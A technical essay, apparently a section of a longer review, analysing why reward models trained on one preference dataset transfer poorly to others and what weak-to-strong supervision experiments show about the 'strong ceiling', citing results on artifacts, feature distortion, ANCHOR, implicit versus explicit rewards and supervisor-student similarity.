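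Raters also disagree within a dataset. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters chose different responses and at least one rater had a strong preference. The gold label for these pairs depends partly on who rated them.

Disagreement between two labelling policies can lower a reward model's accuracy on a new dataset even if the model has learned no artifact. If the disagreements are unrelated to the model's mistakes, they have the same effect as random label noise. By a rough calculation, a model that is 80% accurate on its source would then score 68% on a target whose policy differs on a fifth of pairs.

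If disagreement between the two labeling policies explained the Qwen 8B model's whole drop from 79.2% on HelpSteer3 to 58.4% on Anthropic Helpful, the policies would have to differ on about 36% of pairs. That seems high, even though the figure includes random errors in Anthropic's labels. Disagreement probably explains part of the drop, and artifacts or harder pairs explain the rest. Raters could test this by relabeling a sample of Anthropic Helpful pairs under NVIDIA's rules, because any mistakes that remained would be the model's errors rather than policy disagreements.

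Like noise, disagreement of this kind would reduce the benefit of a larger model but wouldn't usually make it worse than a smaller one. The larger model would do worse only if the disagreements were concentrated in the pairs that it gets right and the smaller model gets wrong. For example, a small model might learn from HelpSteer3 that working code is better than broken code, which raters anywhere would accept. A larger one might also learn that NVIDIA's raters preferred code with plenty of comments. If the target's raters preferred code without comments, the larger model would do worse on the target because it had learned its gold labels better.

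## Why might fine-tuning harm a larger model's transfer?

A larger model can be better at recognising good answers and still do worse on a new dataset, if fine-tuning also makes it rely more on an artifact. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a reward model can use two cues. The core cue is the real quality of the answers, which a small model judges correctly in 70% of pairs and a large model in 75%, in both the source and the target. The artifact might be a popular chatbot's style. It points to the better response in 80% of source pairs but only 45% of target pairs. If a model decides a share *s* of pairs by the artifact and the rest by the core cue, its accuracy is

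$$(1-s)\,k + s\,a$$

where *k* is how often the core cue is right and *a* is how often the artifact is right.

| Model | Pairs decided by the artifact | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 72% | 65% |
| Large | 20% | 76% | 69% |
| Large | 33% | 77% | 65% |
| Large | 60% | 78% | 57% |

The large model stays ahead on the target only while it decides fewer than a third of pairs by the artifact. Held-out source data would not reveal the problem, because source accuracy rises slightly as the model relies more on the artifact. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) similarly proves that, in regression models, relying on an accidental correlation can improve performance on data from the training distribution.

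The larger model did better in 22 of Le and colleagues' 24 transfers, so if reliance on artifacts grows with size, it rarely grows as much as in the last row. Still, there are several reasons why this reliance might grow with size, or why fine-tuning might lower a larger model's accuracy in some other way.

### Could extra capacity increase reliance on an artifact?

A model is overparameterized when it has more than enough parameters to fit every training example, including exceptions to the usual pattern. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied what happens to image classifiers as they pass that point. In one dataset, hair colour correlated with gender, so blond men were rare. In the other, waterbirds mostly appeared in front of water. The researchers measured the error on the worst group, usually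 the rare images in which the correlation does not hold.

Average error fell as the models grew, but worst-group error rose. On the hair-colour task, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while the widest ones had more than 60%. On the bird task, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model large enough to fit all the training data had one below 42.4%.

Sagawa and colleagues' proposed explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. In the illustration above, a large model that fits all 100 source pairs could follow the artifact and memorise the 20 exceptions, or follow the core cue and memorise the 25 pairs where that cue is wrong. On this explanation, training would favour the artifact because it leaves fewer pairs to memorise.

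They proved this for a simple linear classifier. Besides the core cue and the artifact, each example has a long list of random features, which work like a fingerprint. The classifier can memorise an example by putting weight on its fingerprint. Fingerprints barely overlap, so each memorised example adds a similar amount to the squared length of the weight vector **w**. If *n* is the number of examples and *m* is the number that contradict the artifact, then

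$$\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{artifact}}\|^2 \le c_1 + c_2\,m \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\mathbf{w}_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge c_3\,n$$

for some constants. Training converges to the shortest weight vector that fits everything, so when exceptions are rare, the classifier ends up using the artifact.

This harm from size may not carry over to reward models, because it appeared only when the rare groups were given extra weight in training. A small model can't memorise the heavily weighted exceptions, so it has to learn the core cue, while a large one can memorise them and keep relying on the artifact. With ordinary training, which most reward models get, size neither caused nor fixed the reliance on the artifact. Worst-group error was high at every size, above 50% on hair colour and about 44% on the birds.

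The mechanism also requires a strong artifact. The proof assumes that at most about one example in 2,000 contradicts the artifact, and in simulations the harm disappeared when half the examples contradicted it. Length picks the preferred response in only 56% to 59% of pairs in Le and colleagues' helpfulness datasets. A model that relied on length would have to memorise more than 40 exceptions in every 100 pairs, so relying on a reasonably good core cue would require less memorisation. A model could be more likely to rely on a combination of weak artifacts than on any one of them.

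If an artifact is the problem, changing the data may work better than shrinking the model. Sagawa and colleagues discarded examples from the hair-colour data until all the groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this balanced subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. Its average error was about the same as that of the best small model trained on all the data. When trained on the balanced subset, larger models had lower worst-group and average errors than smaller ones.

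Pretraining could instead help a larger model transfer, because the model may recognise good answers more reliably before it sees any preference labels. If its core cue were right in 85% of source pairs, following it would leave 15 exceptions to memorise, against 20 for the artifact, and the same preference for less memorising would favour the core cue. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) makes a related assumption, that pretraining on data broad enough to cover both source and target can produce features useful in both. But broad pretraining also makes a model better at recognising artifacts, such as the style of a particular chatbot. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the dataset.

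### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Fine-tuning can damage features that were good to begin with, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion. They compared fine-tuning, which changes the whole network, with linear probing, which freezes the network and trains only a final layer on top.

In a small example similar to theirs, suppose the right score for a response is twice its accuracy plus twice its safety. The pretrained model already computes a feature equal to accuracy plus safety, so the new scoring layer only has to double that feature. In the source data, accuracy varies but safety is always zero.

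With linear probing, the multiplier moves to 2 and the score is right everywhere. Fine-tuning changes the multiplier and the feature together. If the multiplier starts at 1, training stops once the multiplier and the feature's weight on accuracy have both reached about 1.41, because their product is then 2. The feature's weight on safety stays at 1, since no source example gives a reason to change it. The finished model scores responses as

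$$2 \times \text{accuracy} + 1.41 \times \text{safety}$$

The fine-tuned model is perfect on the source data but undervalues safety. If one response is one unit more accurate and the other is 1.2 units safer, the correct score favours the safer one by 0.4, but the fine-tuned model favours the more accurate one by 0.3.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks, then tested image classifiers on ten distribution shifts. Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on source data, compared with 82.9% for linear probing. On the shifted data, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and linear probing 66.2%. Probing did better on eight of the ten shifts, and the other two used new datasets built to closely match the source.

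Fine-tuning can distort a model's pretrained features because the scoring layer starts out random and the rest of the network shifts to compensate. Training the scoring layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network is meant to prevent this. In experiments, it gave the best average accuracy on both source data (85.7%) and new data (68.9%).

The measured distortion was less clear-cut than in the example, where fine-tuning leaves the weight on safety unchanged. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of source images only about 13% further than those of new images.

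The paper doesn't compare model sizes. Its theory implies that the better the pretrained features are, the worse fine-tuning performs relative to linear probing, so a larger model may lose more from fine-tuning. But the theory compares fine-tuned and frozen versions of the same model. A larger model could lose some of its advantage and still transfer better than a smaller one, whose features fine-tuning also distorts.

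In the one direct comparison here, reward models don't follow the same pattern. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on 400,000 preference pairs and tested it on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and on human judgements from MT-Bench. The table shows accuracy in percent.

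| Training method | Source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, new scoring layer | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Three fine-tuned models combined | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| Fine-tuning with a text-generation term | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The frozen model did worst everywhere, so fine-tuning helped transfer overall. This is probably because the features of a 2B chat model aren't good enough for judging answers without some adjustment. Kumar and colleagues expect probing to outperform fine-tuning only when the features are already good.

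The last row suggests that some distortion still occurred. Yang and colleagues kept the model's original word-predicting layer and trained it, alongside the scoring layer, to give high probability to the preferred responses. This forced the model's internal states to remain useful for writing text. Accuracy rose by 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment and 1.1 points on the source. With a tenth of the training data, it rose by 8.4 points on HHH-Alignment and 2.7 on the source.

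Preserving features may not fully explain why the text term helps transfer. Combining three ordinary reward models doesn't protect any features, yet it gained 3.4 points on HHH-Alignment and slightly more than the text term did on MT-Bench. The text term could also help in the same way as combining models, by making the model less sensitive to quirks of the training pairs.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, propose a different kind of damage. A model can give more extreme scores when the vector of its final internal state is longer. Training favours wider score gaps, which encourages some state vectors to grow much longer than others. They identify this spread in length as the main reason reward models lose accuracy on unseen prompts and responses. When they added a term that pulls the scores in each training batch towards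 a sum of zero, accuracy on complex preference tasks rose by more than 5%.

### Anchoring a reward model to its starting point

Le and colleagues suspected that feature distortion was also behind the poor transfer of their weak-to-strong students. They designed a method called Representation Anchoring (ANCHOR) to limit it:

1. Make a frozen copy of the 8B chat model before training.
2. Use the small reward model to estimate the probability *q* that response A is better than response B.
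3. Train the 8B model so that its own probability *p* is close to *q*.
4. Run both responses through the frozen copy as well, and measure how far the trained model's final-layer states have moved from the copy's.
5. Add this distance, multiplied by a small number λ, to the training penalty.
6. Discard the frozen copy when training ends.

For each pair, the penalty is

$$-\big[q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\big] + \lambda\,\big[D(A) + D(B)\big]$$

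$$D(y) = \frac{1}{d\,|y|}\sum_{t \in y}\big\|h_t - h_t^{\text{frozen}}\big\|^2$$

Here *h* is the state at each response token, *d* is the number of values in that state, and |*y*| is the number of response tokens. The standard setting of λ was 0.0001.

The team tested four simpler restrictions on fine-tuning with Llama 8B and HelpSteer3 to check whether any restriction would do as well. Early stopping ends training when accuracy on held-out source data stops improving. A lower LoRA rank reduces the number of parameters being trained. Weight interpolation trains as usual, then applies only 75% of the resulting change to the weights. L2-SP penalises the distance between the trained weights and their starting values. The table gives accuracy in percent, and some figures are calculated from the published gains over the small model. The confidence term, which rewards the student for confident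 predictions, is from the main experiment.

| Llama 8B, trained on HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels, ordinary training | 75.74 | 54.42 | 68.69 |
| Weak labels, early stopping | 76.50 | 56.76 | 70.15 |
| Weak labels, LoRA rank 8 | 75.52 | 55.82 | 70.03 |
| Weak labels, weight interpolation | 75.41 | 57.08 | 69.21 |
| Weak labels, L2-SP | 76.72 | 57.12 | 72.92 |
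| Weak labels, confidence term | 71.91 | 61.02 | 71.53 |
| Weak labels, ANCHOR | 77.60 | 61.15 | 71.82 |
| Gold labels, ordinary training | 79.34 | 60.98 | 73.50 |

Every method that kept the model closer to its starting point improved transfer to both targets. ANCHOR did best on Anthropic Helpful by 4 points, and L2-SP did best on UltraFeedback by about 1 point. This supports the idea that ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels damages something useful.

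But the confidence term transferred almost as well as ANCHOR without restricting the internal states, though it lost nearly 4 points on the source. The last row is stronger evidence against the distortion explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning on gold labels transferred to Anthropic Helpful about as well as ANCHOR and transferred better to UltraFeedback. The poor result in the first row therefore seems to come largely from mistakes in the weak labels. ANCHOR may help mainly by making those mistakes harder to fit.

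The full results fit this reading. Across all datasets and both model families, ANCHOR beat ordinary weak-label training on 17 of 24 transfers, by an average of 0.9 points. It also gained an average of 1.1 points on source data. If ANCHOR mainly protected general features, we would expect it to help more on new data than on source data. Le and colleagues never applied ANCHOR to a gold-trained model, so we don't know whether anchoring would improve the strong ceiling's transfer.

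The team also directly measured how far each trained Llama model had drifted from the original, using two standard measures of similarity between networks, centred kernel alignment (CKA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Most of the drift was in the middle and final layers, and ANCHOR generally reduced it. The states stayed closest to the original with λ at 0.01, but accuracy on Anthropic Helpful was higher with λ at 0.0001 (61.2%, against 58.2%). Some drift is evidently necessary for learning the task. The best setting, 0.0001, was also the weakest the team tried, so an even weaker anchor might work better.

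Low drift may preserve information that isn't useful for judging answers, so the team froze each trained model and fitted a simple linear classifier to its internal states, using gold labels from HelpSteer3. With ANCHOR's states, the classifier was 75.2% accurate on HelpSteer3, 60.0% on Anthropic Helpful and 70.3% on UltraFeedback. With states from ordinary weak-label training, it scored 71.1%, 55.1% and 69.3%. Preferences were therefore easier to predict from ANCHOR's states, though the gain on UltraFeedback was only about one point. The published comparison doesn't include the original chat model, so it can't show whether ordinary training destroyed information or only failed to add it.

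Drift explains Qwen's poor results on Anthropic Helpful even less well. When Qwen 8B was trained on HelpSteer3 with weak labels, ANCHOR raised accuracy from 72.7% to 76.1% on HelpSteer3 and from 67.6% to 72.1% on UltraFeedback, but lowered it from 59.4% to 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful. Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful fell further, to 54.3%, with a stronger anchor, and was 55.4% when the middle layers were anchored instead.

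Weight interpolation also suggests that fine-tuning didn't ruin features Qwen needed for Anthropic Helpful. If it had, undoing part of the fine-tuning should have helped. Instead, accuracy rose with the fraction of the fine-tuning change applied, from 53.7% at a quarter to 54.9% at half, 55.4% at three quarters and 59.4% with the full change. Small fractions also hurt accuracy on the source, probably because the model had learned its scoring layer and its other changes together. A mismatch between what NVIDIA's raters and Anthropic's raters wanted is a more likely explanation than ruined features.

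### Could the training recipe be to blame?

Le and colleagues trained every model size with the same recipe, which may have overtrained the larger models. The 8B Llama model has wider layers than the 1B model and twice as many of them, so the shared LoRA rank gives it roughly four times as many trainable parameters.

Three passes may be too many for any of these models, since Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models did best after one. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested several settings on models of 2 and 7 billion parameters and chose one pass for reward models of both sizes.

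The larger model may be overtrained even if it does well on source data, because the best stopping point for the source may not be the best one for the target. Kumar and colleagues' image experiments give a rough idea of how much this matters. When they chose the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on the target data instead of the source data, fine-tuning improved from 59.3% to 61.3%. Linear probing, tuned the same way, reached 67.1%, so the better settings recovered less than half of the loss from fine-tuning.

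Early stopping helped the Llama student on new data but hurt the Qwen student, so the evidence for overtraining as an explanation is mixed. It also lowered Qwen's accuracy on the source, from 72.7% to 71.9%. Qwen therefore shows no sign of having trained for too long, at least with weak labels.

Measuring accuracy at several points during gold-label training could help separate the explanations. If overtraining is the cause, the larger model should be more accurate than the smaller one on the target after the first pass but lose that advantage later. If feature distortion is the cause, the larger model should be less accurate on the target throughout training than the same model trained with frozen features. If the cause is growing reliance on an artifact, accuracy should fall mainly on the target pairs in which the artifact favors the wrong response. Le and colleagues report accuracy only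 after the third pass.

### Same size, same data, different transfer

Two reward models of the same size can also transfer differently because of how they produce a score. An explicit reward model has a scoring layer, like nearly all the scalar models described so far. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no scoring layer, but the chatbot it trains still implies a score for any response:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

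This implicit reward is high when the trained chatbot, π, is more likely than the original, π_ref, to write response *y* to prompt *x*. The constant β sets the scale.

Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from three chat models, on three datasets, and tested each on five other datasets. On source data the two kinds were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On new data the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of comparisons, by an average of 3 points and at most 7. Part of the gap could come from differences in training, because the implicit models were trained for two passes at a lower learning rate.

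Razin, Lin and colleagues (*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, 2025) found that which type of reward model transfers better depends on the kind of distribution shift. They trained both types on UltraFeedback, starting from the same six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
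| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

The explicit models led by 6 points when only the wording changed and trailed by 10 when the subject changed. Both gaps are larger than the 3.6 points that the larger models gained on average in Le and colleagues' transfers.

Razin and colleagues explain the result on reworded responses by working out how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other response. If the internal states are fixed, an explicit model's score for that response changes by an amount proportional to

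$$\langle h,\; h^{+} - h^{-}\rangle$$

where *h* is the state for the other response, and *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are the states for the preferred and rejected ones. The score rises if the other response resembles the preferred one more than the rejected one inside the model, whatever words it uses. For an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the two responses share the same tokens. Training can therefore lower the score of a response that means the same as the preferred one but uses different words.

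A small experiment shows how severe this can be. The team trained explicit and implicit reward models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds learned these preferences perfectly. On paraphrases of the same replies, the explicit models scored 100% and the implicit ones about 2%, which means the implicit models almost always preferred the wrong reply.

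Other researchers had suggested that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point in a network once and returning to the start. Such a route is hard to find but easy to check. The implicit model picked the correct route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, though it couldn't produce a single correct route.

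The implicit models' lead on maths and code is harder to explain, and Razin and colleagues do not establish the cause. Lin and colleagues may have missed this lead because their new datasets consisted mainly of chat, question answering and summaries. When Razin and colleagues trained on maths instead and tested on chat and code, both kinds of model did little better than guessing.

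## Is the strong ceiling an upper bound when the test data shift?

The strong ceiling is not an upper bound when the test data shift. It is the score of one trained model, so it is a lower bound on what a model of that size can achieve, and training the same model another way may do better. In 16 of Le and colleagues' 24 transfers, at least one large model trained on a weak supervisor's labels beat the large model trained on gold labels from the same source. Gold labels from the target dataset don't guarantee the best score either. On PKU-SafeRLHF, an 8B Llama model trained on that dataset's own gold labels did worse than a 1B Llama model trained on RAIL.

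### Which model is the ceiling?

When the training and test data come from the same distribution, the strong ceiling is the large model trained on gold labels from that distribution. When the test data come from a different distribution (the target), the term can refer to two models. The source-trained ceiling is trained on the same dataset as the student and only tested on the target. The target-trained ceiling is trained on gold labels from the target, which are not used to train the student.

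Le and colleagues define the strong ceiling as source-trained and use it to calculate PGR on source data. To measure how far students fall short on new data, they use a target-trained ceiling instead.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, instead study a shift between the dataset the weak supervisor learns from and the one it labels. The student is trained on the supervisor's labels for the second dataset and tested on that dataset. The strong ceiling is trained and tested on the same dataset, but with gold labels.

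| Example from | Weak supervisor learns from | Student and ceiling learn from | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful |
| Jeon and colleagues | Anthropic Helpful | Anthropic Harmless | Anthropic Harmless |

In the second design, the distribution shift affects only the supervisor. The ceiling is trained on data that match the test data, so the experiment can't show whether a ceiling trained on source data would still be an upper bound.

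Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, uses several small models as supervisors. The student first trains on the examples on which all the supervisors agree. It then learns the task and how much weight to give each supervisor at the same time, and it usually gives the most weight to the most accurate one. To test RAVEN on preferences, the team trained a 7B Qwen chatbot on preference pairs labelled by half-billion-parameter models, without a reward model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each chatbot's responses, in percent. These win rates are not comparable with preference accuracy.

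| Supervisor's data → student's data | Small model | One supervisor | Average of three | RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful → harmless | 59.82 | 61.38 | 62.73 | 64.04 | 66.98 |
| Summaries → human-like chat | 57.50 | 67.86 | 68.09 | 70.37 | 83.00 |
| Harmless → harmless (no shift) | 59.82 | 61.49 | 61.43 | 63.60 | 66.98 |

No student reached the ceiling here, or in the team's 11 main tests on images and text classification. The small model's score is the same in the first and last rows, as is the ceiling's. This is odd because the small model should have learned from different data in each case, with about three times as many fine-tuning examples in the shifted one. The team may have measured these scores once and used them twice, so the table is poor evidence of how much the shift reduced performance.

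Clymer and colleagues defined a third reference point for GENIES, called target-tuned capability. A reward model might score badly on Spanish instructions because it can't read Spanish, or because its training didn't carry over. To tell these apart, they train the original model on target data with seven methods and take the best result. For US history questions, the best result is about 97%, compared with 84% for the 30B model trained on Python.

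As originally defined, the measure is an upper bound on the results of every source-only method the team has tested. It takes the best result from methods that may use both source and target data, and these methods are allowed to ignore the target data. The bound doesn't cover untested methods. In practice, Clymer and colleagues left out the source data because including it usually made the result worse. This removes the guarantee, because a model trained only on the source data could now score higher.

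The measure can also be too high, because training on the target may teach the model a new skill instead of revealing one it already had. LLaMA 7B reached 99% on hard ordering puzzles after training on them, and the team suspects that the model developed a special-purpose circuit. Target data may also contain artifacts. In the sycophancy datasets, the correct answer is always paired with particular prompts, so a model could score well by recognising the prompts. The team limited target training to 650 examples and made cleaned versions of some datasets, but an audit of the code dataset still found an example whose comments pointed out all the bugs.

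### Students that beat the source-trained ceiling

Le and colleagues trained students with four methods: ordinary training on weak labels, the confidence term, ANCHOR, and SEAM. In SEAM, the 8B chat model writes reasons for preferring each response, and the small model then makes the choice. The count of 16 out of 24 comes from comparing the best of these students with the source-trained ceiling in the full accuracy table.

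The count of 16 transfers in which a student beat the ceiling exaggerates how good the students were, because the ceiling was compared with four students each time. If all five models were equally good, at least one student would beat the ceiling in about 19 of the 24 transfers. Individually, ANCHOR beat the ceiling 11 times, ordinary training nine times, and the confidence term and SEAM seven times each. In four of the 16 cases, the best student beat the ceiling by less than half a point.

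The next table shows the four cases where the margin is statistically significant at the 5% level if the two accuracies are treated as independent. Figures are preference accuracy in percent.

| Model and transfer | Source-trained ceiling | Best student | Target-trained ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | 58.40 | 67.63 (SEAM) | 71.31 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback → Anthropic Helpful | 62.99 | 67.97 (SEAM) | 71.31 |
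| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful → HelpSteer3 | 65.36 | 70.60 (ANCHOR) | 79.23 |
| Llama, Anthropic Harmless → PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.64 | 95.25 (SEAM) | 89.28 |

In 96 comparisons between a student and a ceiling, two or three margins this large would favour the student by chance. The margins in the first two rows are too large for chance to explain. The first, 9.2 points, is more than six standard errors.

One real case is enough to show that the source-trained ceiling isn't an upper bound, and the reason here seems fairly clear. SEAM's labels partly reflect the 8B chat model's judgement before any preference training. The SEAM student trained on HelpSteer3 scored only 64.2% on HelpSteer3 itself, against the ceiling's 79.2%. It probably learned less of NVIDIA's labelling policy and kept more of the chat model's preferences, which happened to match those of Anthropic's raters better.

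Students can also beat the ceiling without any shift. On held-out source data, the best student beat it in eight of 12 comparisons. The four exceptions were HelpSteer3 and RAIL, the two smallest training sets, in both model families. Perhaps each gold label helps more when there are few of them. Another possible explanation is that the ceiling trained on the whole dataset and the students on only half, which would matter most where data are scarce.

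### Gold labels from the target can lose as well

The target-trained ceiling fails most clearly on PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows accuracy on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set for models trained on gold labels from each of the three harmlessness datasets.

| Trained on | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 1.7B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.92 | 89.28 | 87.97 | 88.05 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 90.75 | 92.64 | 87.97 | 93.21 |
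| RAIL | 93.62 | 96.48 | 91.24 | 95.34 |

The 8B Llama model trained on RAIL made about a third as many mistakes as the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, though RAIL's training set is less than a third as large. Even the 1B model trained on RAIL beat the 8B target-trained ceiling by 4.3 points, or nearly four standard errors.

The problem must be in what the models learned from the PKU training pairs. Noise in the test labels can't be the cause, because with a score of 96.5%, only about 3.5% of them could be wrong at random. All eight students trained on weak labels for the same dataset also beat its gold-trained ceiling, by 0.7 to 4.6 points, which suggests that fitting the gold labels closely hurt performance. The training labels may contain mistakes or an artifact, three training passes may have been too many, or the training and test splits may differ. The published results don't distinguish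 between these explanations.

Clymer and colleagues' measure, a model's target accuracy as a share of its target-tuned capability, would have the same problem. If ordinary gold-label training were the best method available for PKU-SafeRLHF, the RAIL-trained model's accuracy would be 108% of its capability.

On the other five datasets, as expected, the target-trained ceiling beat every model trained on a different dataset, whether with gold or weak labels. This held in both model families.

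### How much accuracy is lost in the transfer itself?

Le and colleagues split a student's distance from the target-trained ceiling into two parts. Writing *A* for accuracy on the target, the split is

$$A_{\text{target-trained}} - A_{\text{student}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{target-trained}} - A_{\text{source-trained}})}_{\text{transfer, with gold labels}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{source-trained}} - A_{\text{student}})}_{\text{weak supervision}}$$

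The transfer part is the loss from training a large model on another dataset's gold labels, and the weak-supervision part is the loss from replacing those labels with weak ones. The table gives averages over the 24 transfers, in percentage points.

| Student | Whole gap | Transfer | Weak supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weak-label training | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
| Confidence term | 6.27 | 5.22 | 1.05 |
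| SEAM | 8.05 | 5.22 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | 5.45 | 5.22 | 0.23 |

So most of the shortfall would remain even if the weak supervisor made no mistakes on the source data. But these averages combine positive and negative numbers. For Qwen's transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful with SEAM, the transfer part is 12.9 points and the weak-supervision part is −9.2, which leaves a gap of 3.7.

Transfer also lowered accuracy much more for helpfulness than for harmlessness. The transfer part, calculated from the accuracy table, averages 8.4 points across the helpfulness datasets and 2.0 across the harmlessness datasets. Most of this difference comes from PKU-SafeRLHF. When it is the target, the transfer part averages −5.8 points because the target-trained ceiling is so low. The other harmlessness transfers average 5.9 points.

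The transfer part also reflects more than a loss of judgement. A target-trained model can learn its raters' particular policy and any artifacts in its dataset, and nobody would want a source-trained model to guess an artifact. So some of the 5.2 points may not be worth recovering.

### Why a student can pass the ceiling

In some theoretical work, the ceiling really is a maximum. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, define it as

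$$f_{\text{ceiling}} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; d_P(f^{*}, f)$$

Here *f*\* gives the true label probabilities, 𝓕 is the set of functions the large model can compute from fixed internal features, and *d*<sub>P</sub> is the average error on data from a distribution *P*. The student also belongs to 𝓕, so by definition its error can't be lower than the minimum over 𝓕.

A real ceiling model doesn't meet this definition. Researchers train it on limited data for a set number of passes, and its internal features change during training. They grade it by accuracy, which isn't the quantity that training minimises. When the data shift, the function with the lowest error on the source also need not have the lowest error on the target. Any large model that researchers train is one member of 𝓕, so its score is a lower bound on the best score in the set.

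Yao and colleagues also prove a limit on the student that doesn't involve the ceiling. If *E* is a model's error and *D* is the disagreement between supervisor and student, then for some constant *C*

$$E_{\text{supervisor}} - C\sqrt{D} \;\le\; E_{\text{student}} \;\le\; E_{\text{supervisor}} + C\sqrt{D}$$

A student can therefore beat the ceiling only if it disagrees with its supervisor enough to cover the gap between supervisor and ceiling. When that gap is small, a little disagreement may be enough. The experiments roughly fit this. In Le and colleagues' source tests, the ceiling led the weak supervisor by only 2.2 points on average, and students often beat the ceiling. The gaps were 10 to 29 points on the three question-answering datasets in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026). With seven training methods and two supervisors on each dataset, all 42 student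 scores fell at least 2.8 points short of the ceiling.

The form of the labels may also help a student. A gold label is all or nothing, whereas a weak supervisor usually gives a probability *q* that response A is better. If Δ is the difference between the model's scores for A and B, the slope of the training penalty is

$$\sigma(\Delta) - q$$

For a gold label, *q* is 1 and the slope never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. For a weak label of 0.55, training stops pushing them apart once they differ by about 0.2. If the gold label for a pair is wrong, the ceiling therefore grows more and more confident in the mistake, while a student trained on a weak label near 0.5 learns almost nothing from the pair. Soft labels thus act as regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely.

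EleutherAI similarly compares a pretrained student's initial preference for the truth to a regularised model's preference for simpler answers. The student starts out favouring the truth, although the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's crude rules. But more regularisation of this kind didn't consistently help when EleutherAI had students relabel their training data and trained fresh copies on the new labels, twice over. EleutherAI had already stopped the students' training early, so there may have been little overfitting left to prevent. Training the ceiling on softened gold labels, such as 0.9 in place of 1, would test the explanation directly.

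Weak labels might also filter out an artifact that the small supervisor never learned, such as a preference for code comments. A student trained on those labels could then transfer better than a strong ceiling model that had learned the artifact. This works only if the supervisor is worse at learning the artifact than at learning what matters. The reverse is more likely for an obvious cue such as length.

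### What a supervisor knows that the larger model doesn't

A small model can be right where a large one is wrong. To study how much this matters, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion. They trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used, with no shift between the training and test data.

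To measure how alike two models are, they compare how often the models agree with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

Two models that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 68% of them if their errors were unrelated. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. The team's version also accounts for each model's confidence.

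Students gained more on tasks where they were less like their supervisors (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain). Differences in accuracy between the two models explained much of this correlation, but −0.35 remained after the team controlled for them. The supervisors therefore seem to have passed on some knowledge that the students lacked.

Goel and colleagues argue that the usual ceiling, the accuracy of a large model trained on gold labels, is too low because it leaves out questions that only the weak supervisor answers correctly. These made up 2.9% of the questions in their tests. The large models started at 75.1% accuracy and gained 7.4 points from weak labels and 11.2 from gold labels. A student that was right whenever either the supervisor or the gold-trained model was right would gain 14.1 points, and the team proposes this as the new ceiling.

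That figure is too high a target. The gold-trained models got about 14% of the questions wrong, and the supervisor was right on only about a fifth of those, whereas random guessing on yes-or-no questions would be right on half. Some of the supervisor's extra correct answers are probably luck, and a student cannot identify which ones are reliable.

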